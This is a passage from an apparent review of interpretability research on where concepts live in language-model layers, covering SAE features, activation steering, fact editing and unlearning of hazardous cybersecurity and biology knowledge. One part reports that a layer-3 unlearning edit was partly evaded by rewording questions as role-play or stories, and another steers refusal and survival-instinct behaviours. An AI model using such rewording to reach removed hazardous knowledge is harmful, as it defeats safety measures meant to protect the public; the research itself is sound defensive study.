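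A feature counts as "new" at layer 12 of Pythia if layer 6 doesn't predict it, so any layer in between may have written it. The prediction uses only the same token's vector, so if an attention head copies a France feature from "Louvre" to a later token, the feature counts as new there, although the model computed it earlier at "Louvre". The prediction is also linear, so anything that only a nonlinear method could predict stays in the remainder.

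Identifying which features are new at a layer doesn't necessarily help with removing a concept. In one test on Pythia, researchers ablated features to remove an attribute that was only spuriously related to the correct answer, while keeping the information needed for the task. Ordinary SAEs scored higher in all eight comparisons than a method that leaves carried-forward features out of its dictionary, though every score was close to zero or negative. This is possibly because the model still uses those features and the method can't target them directly.

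Lindsey and colleagues compared what goes into an MLP step with what comes out by training a crosscoder on the residual stream before the step and on the step's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those found only before the step, only in its output, or in both. The newly computed features, those found only in the output, often seemed more abstract than their inputs. For example, one responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while its inputs each responded to particular words of this kind. This observation is informal, but it comes closer to showing that a layer creates an abstraction than finding an abstract feature in the residual stream does.

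The MLP seems to pass on many of the features found in both places, changing their direction but not what they respond to. This may explain some of the drift between layers. Even an SAE trained on a layer's MLP output can therefore find features that the layer merely relayed. Andrylie and colleagues' language survey used SAEs of this kind, so its counts reflect what each layer writes more closely than residual-stream counts would, but they may still include relayed features.

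### What "found at layer L" can mean

If an SAE trained on the residual stream finds a feature at layer L, the feature is readable there on at least some tokens. The model must therefore have written at least part of it at or before layer L and not yet removed it. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the first half of the model was enough to make the features found at the halfway point readable, but they could also be readable at 20% or 80% depth.

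Training SAEs with the same settings on earlier layers would show where the feature first becomes readable. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, researchers typically train SAEs on a layer's attention and MLP outputs as well as on the residual stream. If the feature is missing from the residual stream before layer L but present in that layer's MLP output, layer L probably helped to write it. The test should use many different prompts, because the layer at which a feature is active can change with the token.

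The OthelloGPT experiments showed that failing to find a feature at a layer is weak evidence that the concept is absent there, so a probe at the same layer is a useful check.

None of these comparisons shows which later layers use the feature. Balcells and colleagues ran a small test, ablating features and measuring the effect on features in the next layer. More highly correlated pairs tended to show larger effects, but the relationship was weak, and redundant features could have hidden some effects.

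## Detecting a concept and driving the output

Premise 3 is that the layer where a concept is easiest to read is also a good layer at which to change behaviour. The evidence for this is mixed. In some chat models, the best layers for reading a concept and for changing behaviour are close together. But many SAE features that reliably detect something have little useful effect when researchers amplify them, and finding where a model stores a fact has proved a poor guide to where to edit it.

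### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which mainly raise the probability of particular tokens it writes. They picked 100 random SAE features from the residual stream at each layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), 6,800 in total, and gave each two scores.

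Both scores use the same kind of token list. To make the list, the researchers apply the logit lens to the feature's direction and keep the 20 highest-ranked tokens. For a hair feature, the list starts with different spellings of "hair" and "hairs".

The input score uses up to 100 passages in which the feature is strongly active. It is the fraction of passages in which the token with the highest activation is on the list. If this is true of 40 out of 50 passages, the score is 0.8.

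The output score measures what happens when the feature is amplified. The researchers run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature. They then look at whichever token on the list the model now ranks highest:

P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P(with amplification) − P(without amplification)

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank, and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

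Suppose V is 250,000. Without amplification, "hair" has rank 5,000 and a probability of 0.00001, so P is 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 0.00001. With amplification, "hair" has rank 1 and a probability of 0.6, so P is almost exactly 0.6. The output score is therefore about 0.6.

The rank makes very little difference to the output score. A token with a probability of at least 0.01 must be among the top 100, so in this example its rank lowers P by at most 0.04%. So in practice, the output score is the probability of a single token. If a feature raised 20 different words for hair to 0.04 each, the model would write one of them 80% of the time, but the feature's score would be only about 0.04.

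In both models, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. Between these, from about 50% to 66% depth, both scores are low. Arad and colleagues note that this agrees with Lad and colleagues' finding that neurons promoting particular tokens appear from about halfway through the layers.

A feature rarely has both a high input score and a high output score. One early feature, for the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A later one, for hair, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified the hair feature by a suitable amount, the model continued "She saw a" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

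### Choosing features by their output score

To test whether the output score predicts steering success, the researchers had the models continue 50 short prompts while they amplified one feature. They counted how often tokens from the feature's list appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average count was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Even a threshold of 0.01, which excluded about 60% of features, raised the average by around 0.4. Excluding the same number at random made no significant difference.

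Depth accounts for some of this improvement. With features from only the later layers (from about 60% depth in the 9B model and 65% in the 2B model), average success was already about 0.8. Filtering these features by output score raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the choice of feature matters even within a suitable range of layers.

The test is partly circular, because the score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing steering methods, is a more independent check. It has 500 concepts for each of four locations: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B (42% and 81% depth) and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B (50% and 76%). A language model gives each steered text three grades from 0 to 2, for inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades,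 so a text that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

Wu and colleagues found that telling the model to include a concept worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive at either steering or detecting concepts. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE steering test on the 9B model, with and without filtering by output score. The table combines both sets of results.

| Method | Layer 20 (50%) | Layer 31 (76%) |
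|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

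In Arad and colleagues' experiments, the strictest filter raised SAE steering scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They describe a nearly threefold improvement, but that is relative to the original AxBench result. Their SAE scores were already higher than that result without the filter, perhaps because they used different instructions and a different model as the judge.

The filtered scores also can't be compared directly with the other methods' scores. AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature, so excluding a feature excludes its concept. The other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts, while the filtered scores cover only those that remain, and the paper doesn't report how many there are. The results show that the output score helps identify features that steer well, but not that an SAE has such a feature for every concept someone might choose.

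Layer 20 has the highest filtered SAE score, even though features with high output scores are uncommon about halfway through the model. ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means also did better there than at layer 31. So a middle layer can work well for steering if the direction is well chosen.

### Whether good detectors steer well

Arad and colleagues conclude that a feature's activations are a poor predictor of how well the feature will steer the model's output. Work from 2026 suggests that this finding depends on how carefully researchers measure what a feature detects.

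Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend SAEs against AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of asking a language model to label a few strong examples. A feature matches "baseball" if it is active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and is rarely active in other posts. They then excluded rare tags and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They also adjusted the steering strength for each feature separately.

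They tested this at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers (43% and 79% depth). They had developed the method at layer 32, because they expected steering to work well in the second half of the model, and chose layer 17 arbitrarily to see whether it also worked earlier in the model. They report that SAE steering came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench, though prompting still worked better. Features they selected without using the output score were also "surprisingly causal" of the concepts in their labels. So a feature that detects a concept consistently across many labelled texts may be a better candidate for steering than one whose label describes only its strongest examples.

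Ranking features by how well they detect a concept can still miss some that steer well. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that rank features by how differently they respond to two contrasting sets of texts. For each method, they kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Some of the resulting sets of 100 steered better than the top 100 features.

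The researchers attribute this partly to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these rank low even though they steer about as well as the others. Adding features similar to the top-ranked ones improved the average success rate in all 24 comparisons across two models, though the gains ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 percentage points.

The same study also steered with the directions of linear probes, which tests more directly whether a direction that detects a concept well also steers well. In making Gemma 2 2B less toxic, the probe's direction raised the success rate only from 62.5% to 63.5%, while the difference between the average activations for the two sets of texts raised it to 70.8%. For sentiment, the probe's direction did slightly better than the difference between averages, raising the rate from 38.5% to 44.8% rather than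 42.5%. A probe can separate two groups of texts using any difference between their activations, including one that later layers hardly use.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

The low scores around half depth don't necessarily mean that features there have little effect. Both of Arad and colleagues' scores compare a feature with a list of 20 tokens, and an abstract feature may not have a suitable list. A sarcastic sentence, for instance, can contain almost any words. A sarcasm feature that made hundreds of different continuations slightly more likely would have an output score near zero, like a feature that did nothing.

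The "primary" feature shows how the score can miss an effect. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The score was still near zero because it is based on tokens such as "primary" itself. Similarly, amplifying a feature for "contact" at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B (73% depth) makes the model repeat "lenses". That feature has a high input score and a moderate output score.

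Filtering by output score could therefore exclude the features that matter most for removing deception or flattery. For these features, it would be better to steer with each one and have a judge grade the whole text, as AxBench does.

Liu and Deng (2026) provide evidence that middle-layer features have functions that token lists don't capture. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, they studied features through the weights of the SAE and the model, without running text through either. They first counted the features whose direction points to a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "Trust" and "distrust". In both Gemma 2 models, these features were common in the first layers, less common in the middle and common again near the end.

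They then calculated how each feature would affect the next layer's attention step. Each position has a query and a key, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how strongly the first attends to the second. A feature can change both the query and the key at a position by changing the residual stream there. In the Gemma models, the features' combined attention scores were highest in the middle layers, where features were least aligned with particular tokens.

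To check these calculations, Liu and Deng ablated features while the model was processing text. They compared features that seemed to have a specialised role in queries with features of similar size active at the same position. Ablating the specialised features typically changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as ablating the others. A feature can thus affect where the model moves information without promoting any recognisable group of tokens.

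These results support the objection to token-based scores, but they don't show that the middle-layer features are abstract. A feature that directs attention could respond to punctuation or the start of a sentence. The calculation also covers only the next layer, and features with specialised roles in attention appear at every depth.

The pattern differs in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The share of features that point to a coherent group of output tokens starts near zero and rises to more than 50% at the last layer. Features that align with input tokens are common at first and almost absent after the first third. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the models' design. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, while Llama 3.1 8B uses two separate matrices.

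Whether a model uses the same matrix for input and output affects how far Arad and colleagues' results apply to it. Their input score uses the output matrix to make its list of tokens, which works in Gemma's early layers because the input matrix is the same. Llama has separate matrices, so the formula would probably give many of its early features low input scores even if they reliably detect particular tokens.

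### Locating a fact and editing it

The best-known evidence against premise 3 concerns facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layer where a model seems to store a fact is the best layer for changing it. They studied GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts it could recall.

They located the facts by causal tracing. For example, when the prompt says that the Space Needle is in the city of, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then repeat the noisy run but restore the original MLP outputs at one token position in a few neighbouring layers. If the answer recovers, those outputs must contain information about it:

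tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(original) − p(noisy))

If restoring the outputs raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, the tracing effect is 0.469 / 0.922, or about 0.51.

For the edits, they mainly used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They tried it at nine layers, from the first to the last. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

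ROME edits layer 6 (21% depth) by default, a choice based on averaging tracing results over many facts. Edits there had an average success of 99%. But facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and edit success. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

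The improvement is small partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and a second model. They also tried four other kinds of edit, including one they call fact erasure, although it suppresses the true answer by making it less likely. Across all these tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2%.

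Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some of them happen to. An edit at another layer can then override what those layers contribute, so someone who wants to insert a new answer doesn't have to edit the layers that store the old one.

If an edit at layer 16 changes a model's behaviour, that is also little evidence that the model represents that behaviour at layer 16. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) presents a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one case, the best edits at random locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

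*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies directly to Hase and colleagues, giving localisation a larger role and arguing that the method of localisation matters. It reports that some methods find the components that turn an already retrieved fact into an answer. Edits to these components are fragile because the fact is still available in other forms. Edits to the components that retrieve the fact were more robust, since they prevent it from entering the residual stream.

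*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ranks groups of neighbouring layers by their tracing effect and by how well editing works there, in two models that generate text by diffusion. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing in Dream worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts rather than averages. Tracing may identify a good layer for most facts in a model without showing where to edit any particular one. The researchers chose their editing layers by testing edits directly.

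All of these studies except Wang and Veitch's concern individual facts, and most of their edits changed the model's weights, so their results may not apply to steering or ablating an abstract concept while the model is running.

### Where steering works best

The strongest support for premise 3 comes from layer sweeps, in which researchers apply the same kind of steering at one layer after another and compare the effects. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) did this for two chat models, studying seven behaviours including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination.

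Their method uses pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the final answer letter. One answer shows the behaviour and the other its opposite. The researchers record the residual stream at the answer letter, subtract the second vector from the first, and average the differences over many pairs. The result is a steering vector, which they add or subtract.

The steering tests covered every layer, using 50 new questions per behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours, at just over 40% depth. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the best layer was usually 14 or 15, at about 35% to 40% depth. The best layers were similar for all seven behaviours.

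In these models, steering worked best near the layers where the behaviours became readable. The researchers plotted the activations for each pair of answers in two dimensions. About a third of the way through the layers, the answers that showed a behaviour separated from those that didn't. For refusal in the 7B model, this happened suddenly at layer 10, three layers before the best layer for steering.

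Being able to read a concept in the later layers isn't enough to drive the output from there. The steering vectors changed more slowly from layer to layer in the second half of the model, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the representation has settled. But when they added the layer 13 vector at other layers of the 7B model, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, a little over halfway through. They suggest that by then the model may already have used the information for further processing. At some layers before 13, the vector had a stronger effect than at layer 13.

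The sweep used the same multiplier at every layer, which is a weakness because activations generally get larger with depth and the best multiplier may differ between layers. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this could have skewed their result. The fixed multiplier might also explain part of the drop around layer 17, because a vector from layer 13 would be small compared with activations in later layers.

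*PERSONA* (2026) found a peak at a later layer for personality traits. It made ten steering vectors, one for each end of five traits, and tested them at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Layer 20, at just over 70% depth, had the highest average score and was best for eight of the ten vectors. The study also used a fixed multiplier, and because it tested only every fifth layer, the true peak could be anywhere from layer 16 to layer 24, or roughly 57% to 86% depth.

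The middle third contains the best layers for the Llama 2 models, but probably not for this Qwen model. Researchers often test layers for the model and behaviour they are studying instead of relying on a general rule. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) tests every layer of three Llama 2 models, including the 70B version. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the persona vectors method for controlling character traits also selects the layer with the strongest steering effect.

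### Adding a concept and removing one

Most of this evidence is about making models express a concept. Arad and colleagues only amplified features, and AxBench gives higher scores to texts that include a concept. The best layer for adding a concept may be the wrong one for removing it, because adding it requires only one effective route to the output, while removing it means dealing with every route.

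In the earlier example, three layers of a 24-layer model each write 1 unit of a sarcasm feature. Suppose now that these are layers 8, 14 and 16, and that they write it only when sarcasm suits the text. Layer 20 makes sarcastic wording more likely if the total is at least 2 units. A researcher can therefore make a neutral text sarcastic by adding 3 units after any layer from 1 to 19, including layer 12, at 50% depth.

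Ablating the feature after layer 12 removes only the unit from layer 8. If layers 14 and 16 then add one unit each, the total is 2 and the model remains sarcastic. Ablating after layer 16 (67% depth) removes all 3 units. But if layer 18 also uses the feature, for example to determine how the next sentence begins, ablating after layer 19 is too late to prevent that.

Steering and removal may also need different features. Amplifying an output feature for "hair" is a good way to get the word into a text, but ablating that feature may only make the model write "curls" instead, leaving the concept intact. Removal might work better on an earlier feature that several output features depend on, even if its output score is low.

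Subtracting a steering vector differs from removing a concept. Subtraction pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour in every text, while ablation has no effect where the feature is inactive. Adding and subtracting a vector can also differ greatly in strength. At layer 13 of Llama 2 13B, adding the vector for survival instinct raised the average probability of matching answers from 0.35 to 0.63, but subtracting it lowered the probability only to 0.28. For refusal, adding the vector raised the probability from 0.78 to 0.86, while subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. Adding had the larger effect for five of the seven behaviours. Starting points probably explain some of this, since a behaviour that is already common has less room to increase. But a strong effect from adding a concept at some layer isn't enough to predict the effect of removing it there.

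## Removing a concept at different layers

Few studies have tried to remove the same concept at different depths, so there is little evidence for testing premise 4, that changing one layer is enough to remove a concept. In the clearest comparison, the effect was strongest 15% of the way through the model, well before the middle layers. But that comparison measured only how much the model forgot, and a later test at the same layer damaged general knowledge about as much as knowledge of the target topic. Two studies that changed several layers at once had much milder side effects.

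### Choosing features to remove

Removing a body of knowledge from a model is often called unlearning. Unlearning studies usually start with a forget set, which is text covering what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text covering what it should keep. Researchers run both sets through the model and an SAE, and look for features that are active on the forget set but mostly inactive on the retain set.

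Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, do this by measuring how often each feature is active. They discard features that are active on more than a small share of the retain set, such as 1%, and keep the ones that are active most often on the forget set. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* also takes the strength of the activations into account:

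forget score = average of Σa² over the texts in the forget set

retain score = average of Σa² over the texts in the retain set

ratio = forget score / retain score

Here a is the feature's activation at one token, and the sum covers all tokens in a text. The method keeps features with a high ratio, then takes those with the highest forget scores. Suppose a feature for commas scores 50 on both sets, one for malware scores 20 on the forget set and 0.2 on the other, and one for a rare file name scores 0.1 and 0.0001. The ratios are 1, 100 and 1,000. The method drops the comma feature because its ratio is low, then ranks the malware feature above the file-name feature because its forget score is higher.

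The result depends heavily on the retain set. Both studies used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. When the second study used it to find cybersecurity features, the top 20 included features for computing systems, technology in general and national security. Encyclopedia articles contain little about computing, so comparing with them can't separate hacking from the rest of computing. *CRISP* uses retain sets from the same field as the target, such as general biology when the target is hazardous biology.

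### Setting a feature to zero or below

Farrell and colleagues found that ablating the chosen features, which means setting them to zero, was ineffective. For example, they tested a feature for evolution and adaptation at layer 9 of Gemma 2B, an older Google model with 18 layers (50% or 56% depth, depending on whether the numbering starts at 1 or 0). The correct answer to one biology question strongly activated this feature, but when they set the feature to zero, the model still gave that answer with a probability above 0.99.

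They then tried clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed negative value wherever it would have been active. Values down to −5 had little effect. Between −10 and −15 the correct answer became less likely, and by about −20 the model chose one particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest activation in the benchmark's text was 10.9, so this last result required a negative value almost twice as large as any activation the feature normally reached there.

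Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs. When a concept is spread over many features, steering a few of them, for example by setting them to a negative value, can be enough to change what the model does. Setting features to zero removes the concept's influence only if the researcher has found all of them, so zeroing is a good test of whether the chosen features contain the whole concept.

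An SAE feature can also miss some examples of its concept. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use fewer active features if its "mammal" feature stays inactive on text about pigs and its "pig" feature represents both concepts. Clamping "mammal" would then have no effect on that text. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption.

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* steers instead of clamping. The two operations are:

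Clamping: f → −c, wherever f > 0

Steering: x → x + α·d, with α below zero

Here f is the feature's activation, x is the residual stream and d is the feature's direction. Clamping, like ablation, has no effect where the feature is inactive, but steering, as written here, changes every text.

### A sweep over six layers

The same paper, by Xu Wang and colleagues, contains the most direct comparison of layers. The researchers object that earlier studies chose a layer, such as layer 7, without enough evidence, so they tested six of the 26 layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Counting from layer 0, these were two shallow layers (3 and 7, at 15% and 31% depth), two middle layers (11 and 15, at 46% and 62%) and two deep layers (19 and 23, at 77% and 92%).

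At each layer, they steered with the top 10, 50 and 100 features for cybersecurity, then measured accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in that field. The only ranking they mention for this step is by the features' sparsity on the forget set, so they may not have used the retain set. Averaged over the three numbers of features, accuracy fell most at layer 3, and the effect shrank steadily with depth. They used layer 3 for their later SAE experiments.

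One possible reason is that edits in late layers come too late to have much effect, as Panickssery and colleagues suggested for steering. Karvonen and colleagues describe a clear case from a spelling task, where ablating a feature at the word in question affects the answer in early and middle layers but not in later ones, because by then the model has moved the information to the last token. This would favour early layers for removing knowledge too.

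Other explanations have less to do with the topic. Lawson and colleagues found that the residual stream vector gets longer with depth. Suppose its length is 100 at layer 3 and 400 at layer 23. Steering with a strength of −200 then adds a vector twice as long as the original at layer 3, but only half as long at layer 23. If the researchers used the same strength throughout, layer 3 had a large advantage. A disturbance at layer 3 also passes through 22 later layers, so it has more opportunity to disrupt unrelated processing.

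### Forgetting or general damage

If the last two explanations are right, an early edit should also damage other abilities. The sweep can't show this because it reports only accuracy on the forget benchmark, which drops whether the model has lost its knowledge of cybersecurity or can no longer understand questions.

Wang and colleagues do measure other abilities in a later experiment at layer 3, where they steer with a single feature for cyber threats. MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests mathematics. All figures are percentages.

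| Steering strength | Cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.59 | 56.83 | 49.20 | 43.75 |
| −200 | 29.94 | 35.79 | 0 | 0 |
| −500 | 27.13 | 25.07 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing gives about 25% on both the cybersecurity questions and MMLU, because each question has four possible answers. Before the edit, the model scored 12.6 points above guessing on cybersecurity and 31.8 points above on MMLU. At a strength of −200, it lost 61% of its margin on cybersecurity and 66% of its margin on MMLU. At −500, its MMLU score was no better than guessing. The edit therefore harmed knowledge of cybersecurity no more than general knowledge.

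The sweep used more features, and possibly a different strength, so damage may not explain its layer 3 result to the same extent. A deeper layer with a smaller effect could still be the better choice. If steering at layer 15 lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 4 points but left MMLU unchanged, it would be much closer to removing the concept.

A fair comparison between layers would first limit the loss of general accuracy. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a different type of SAE, reports the strongest forgetting achieved while accuracy on MMLU stays above 0.99. To apply this rule, the sweep would adjust the strength at each layer until general accuracy was just above the limit, then compare how much the model had forgotten.

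The edit at layer 3 was also easy to get around. When the researchers reworded the cybersecurity questions, for example as role-play or part of a story, the steered model's score rose from 29.94% to between 33% and 42%, so some of the knowledge was evidently still available.

Removing a concept at an early layer doesn't have to cause this much damage. The paper's own method retrains weights in layers 1 to 3 (8% to 15% depth). It trains the model to replace its activations on the forget set with a random vector built from features unrelated to the topic, while keeping its activations on the retain set close to the original. It also discourages weight changes outside the directions of the topic's features. The method lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 23.91%, about what guessing would give, while MMLU fell only from 56.83% to 55.55% and GSM8K from 43.75% to 42.08%. The other retraining methods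 in the paper changed the same three layers, so these results don't show whether middle layers would have worked better.

### An early layer and a middle layer

Farrell and colleagues worked at two depths, one in each of two models. In Gemma 2B they chose layer 9 using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see where this changes the answer. This gave them some evidence for that layer, although Hase and colleagues' results suggest that locating an answer is a poor guide to where to edit it. In Gemma 2 2B they used a public SAE at layer 3.

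To test only knowledge that the model had, the researchers started with 1,273 questions on hazardous biology and kept those it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. For Gemma 2B, 172 questions passed. But the model still got 39 of these right in every order when the researchers left out the question and showed only the options. Such benchmarks therefore partly measure skill at taking exams, and an edit can lower the score by disrupting that skill.

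At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that retrains weights to scramble the model's activations on the forget set. Both methods could achieve similar forgetting. Clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated questions more than RMU did, but had less effect on how well the model predicted ordinary web text. They tried RMU at layers 3, 7 and 11 (15%, 31% and 46% depth), but don't separate its results by layer.

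Another of their experiments tests whether clamping depends on the directions of the topic's own features. They used the same features to decide when to intervene, but replaced each feature's direction with that of a random feature. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, this made the model forget much less, and its predictions on ordinary text got worse. At layer 9 of Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well as the original ones.

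The features at that middle layer seem to have been useful mainly for detecting biology, after which almost any large disturbance would have lowered accuracy. Depth may not explain the contrast between the two models, because they also had different SAEs and the researchers selected the features in different ways. Still, a fall in accuracy after an edit at half depth is weak evidence that the edit removed a concept located there, unless edits along random directions have less effect.

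### Several layers at once

*CRISP* separates the layers where it reads features from the layers it changes. It picks features that are active on more tokens of the target texts than of the retain texts, and keeps those whose total activation is at least three times as high on the target texts. It then uses LoRA to train small additions to the model's weights that make these features less active on the target texts. Two further terms in the training objective keep the model's activations close to those of the original model on the retain texts and on a few harmless sentences about the topic.

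The weight changes are confined to layers 3 to 9, which is 15% to 38% depth in Gemma 2 2B and 13% to 31% in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose these layers because earlier work had found interventions in early layers more effective for unlearning. That reason doesn't apply to the SAE layers, which extend much deeper into the model. The researchers tried two sets of SAE layers per model and chose between them in a search over 200 configurations.

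For Gemma, the search chose between every second layer from 4 to 14 (19% to 58% depth) and every second layer from 4 to 20 (19% to 81%). It selected the shorter set for both biology and cybersecurity. For Llama, it chose between every second layer from 4 to 18 (16% to 59%) and every second layer from 4 to 28 (16% to 91%). It selected the shorter set for cybersecurity and the longer one for biology. The search rewarded forgetting but also penalised losses on the retain set and MMLU, which makes it fairer than a comparison of forgetting alone. It also varied the number of features, the strength and the learning rate, so the selected sets don't show how much the choice of layers contributed.

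The edits were much more selective than steering at layer 3. In Llama, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1% and MMLU from 61.2% to 60.3%. The edits harmed writing more, with the average fluency score on biology prompts falling from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. In a separate test that removed knowledge of Harry Potter, MMLU fell by 5.3 points in Llama and 4.2 in Gemma, so the side effects depend on the topic as well as the method.

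Removing a concept at one layer might not be enough, because related features appear at several layers. At layers 20, 22 and 24 of Llama (66%, 72% and 78% depth), the paper lists features for viruses, for the hosts of infections and for shingles. Blocking these features only at layer 20 might leave the versions at layers 22 and 24 active if later layers could compute them from other information. *CRISP* avoids depending on any one layer by training against the features at many depths, while changing the model early enough to affect nearly all of them.

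### Benchmark tests at a fixed layer

*SAEBench* has three removal tests that could, in principle, be used to compare layers. One measures unlearning, using the same kind of clamping that Farrell and colleagues used. The other two set features to zero and measure the effect on probes.

In the first of these, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from biographies in which gender gives the answer away. They then zero a small number of features related to gender and check whether the probe gets better at recognising the profession when gender is no longer a clue. *AbsTopK* uses a normalised score, which is usually written as:

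score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (best accuracy − original accuracy)

The best accuracy is that of a probe trained directly on the intended property. A score of 1 means that the ablation brought the probe up to that accuracy.

The other test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing one concept affects similar ones. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes it, researchers train four probes, one for each class in a group. They zero the features that matter most to one probe and compare its drop in accuracy with the average drop for the other three.

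Karvonen and colleagues ran such tests on more than 200 SAEs that they had trained, but at only one layer per model. In Gemma 2 2B they used layer 12, at 50% depth. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, they used layer 8, which they also call a middle layer, although it is at 67% or 75% depth, depending on how the layers are numbered. They acknowledge that SAEs may behave differently at other layers and leave this to future work. The main results therefore show that some SAEs separate concepts better than others at half depth, but they don't show that half depth is a good place to separate them.

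A comparison of layers would have to control for dictionary size. When the number of ablated features was fixed, most types of SAE got worse at removing spurious correlations as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The researchers suspect that feature splitting is the cause. If one layer had an SAE with 16,000 features and another had one with 65,000, the first could look better for removal merely because its dictionary was smaller.

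The two probe tests also use recorded activations and don't run the rest of the model. Removing gender from the activations at layer 12 can therefore score highly even if the model could still compute the person's gender at layer 16.

### Removing a gender cue

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues adapted. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers of Pythia-70M, then chose which features to consider based on each feature's effect, without first choosing a layer.

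Their classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's loss would change without it:

effect = loss with the feature set to zero − normal loss

Calculating every feature's effect exactly would take a separate run for each one, so they used gradients, which estimate many effects at once. The simplest estimate was accurate for most features but too low for those in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they switched to a slower method that averages gradients over ten steps. Anyone who uses the simplest estimate to locate a concept could overlook the early layers.

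This gave 67 features. The researchers read examples for each, judged that 55 were unrelated to the profession, and set those to zero. The table shows the results on balanced data, where guessing the person's gender would be right half the time. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy among male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
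| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
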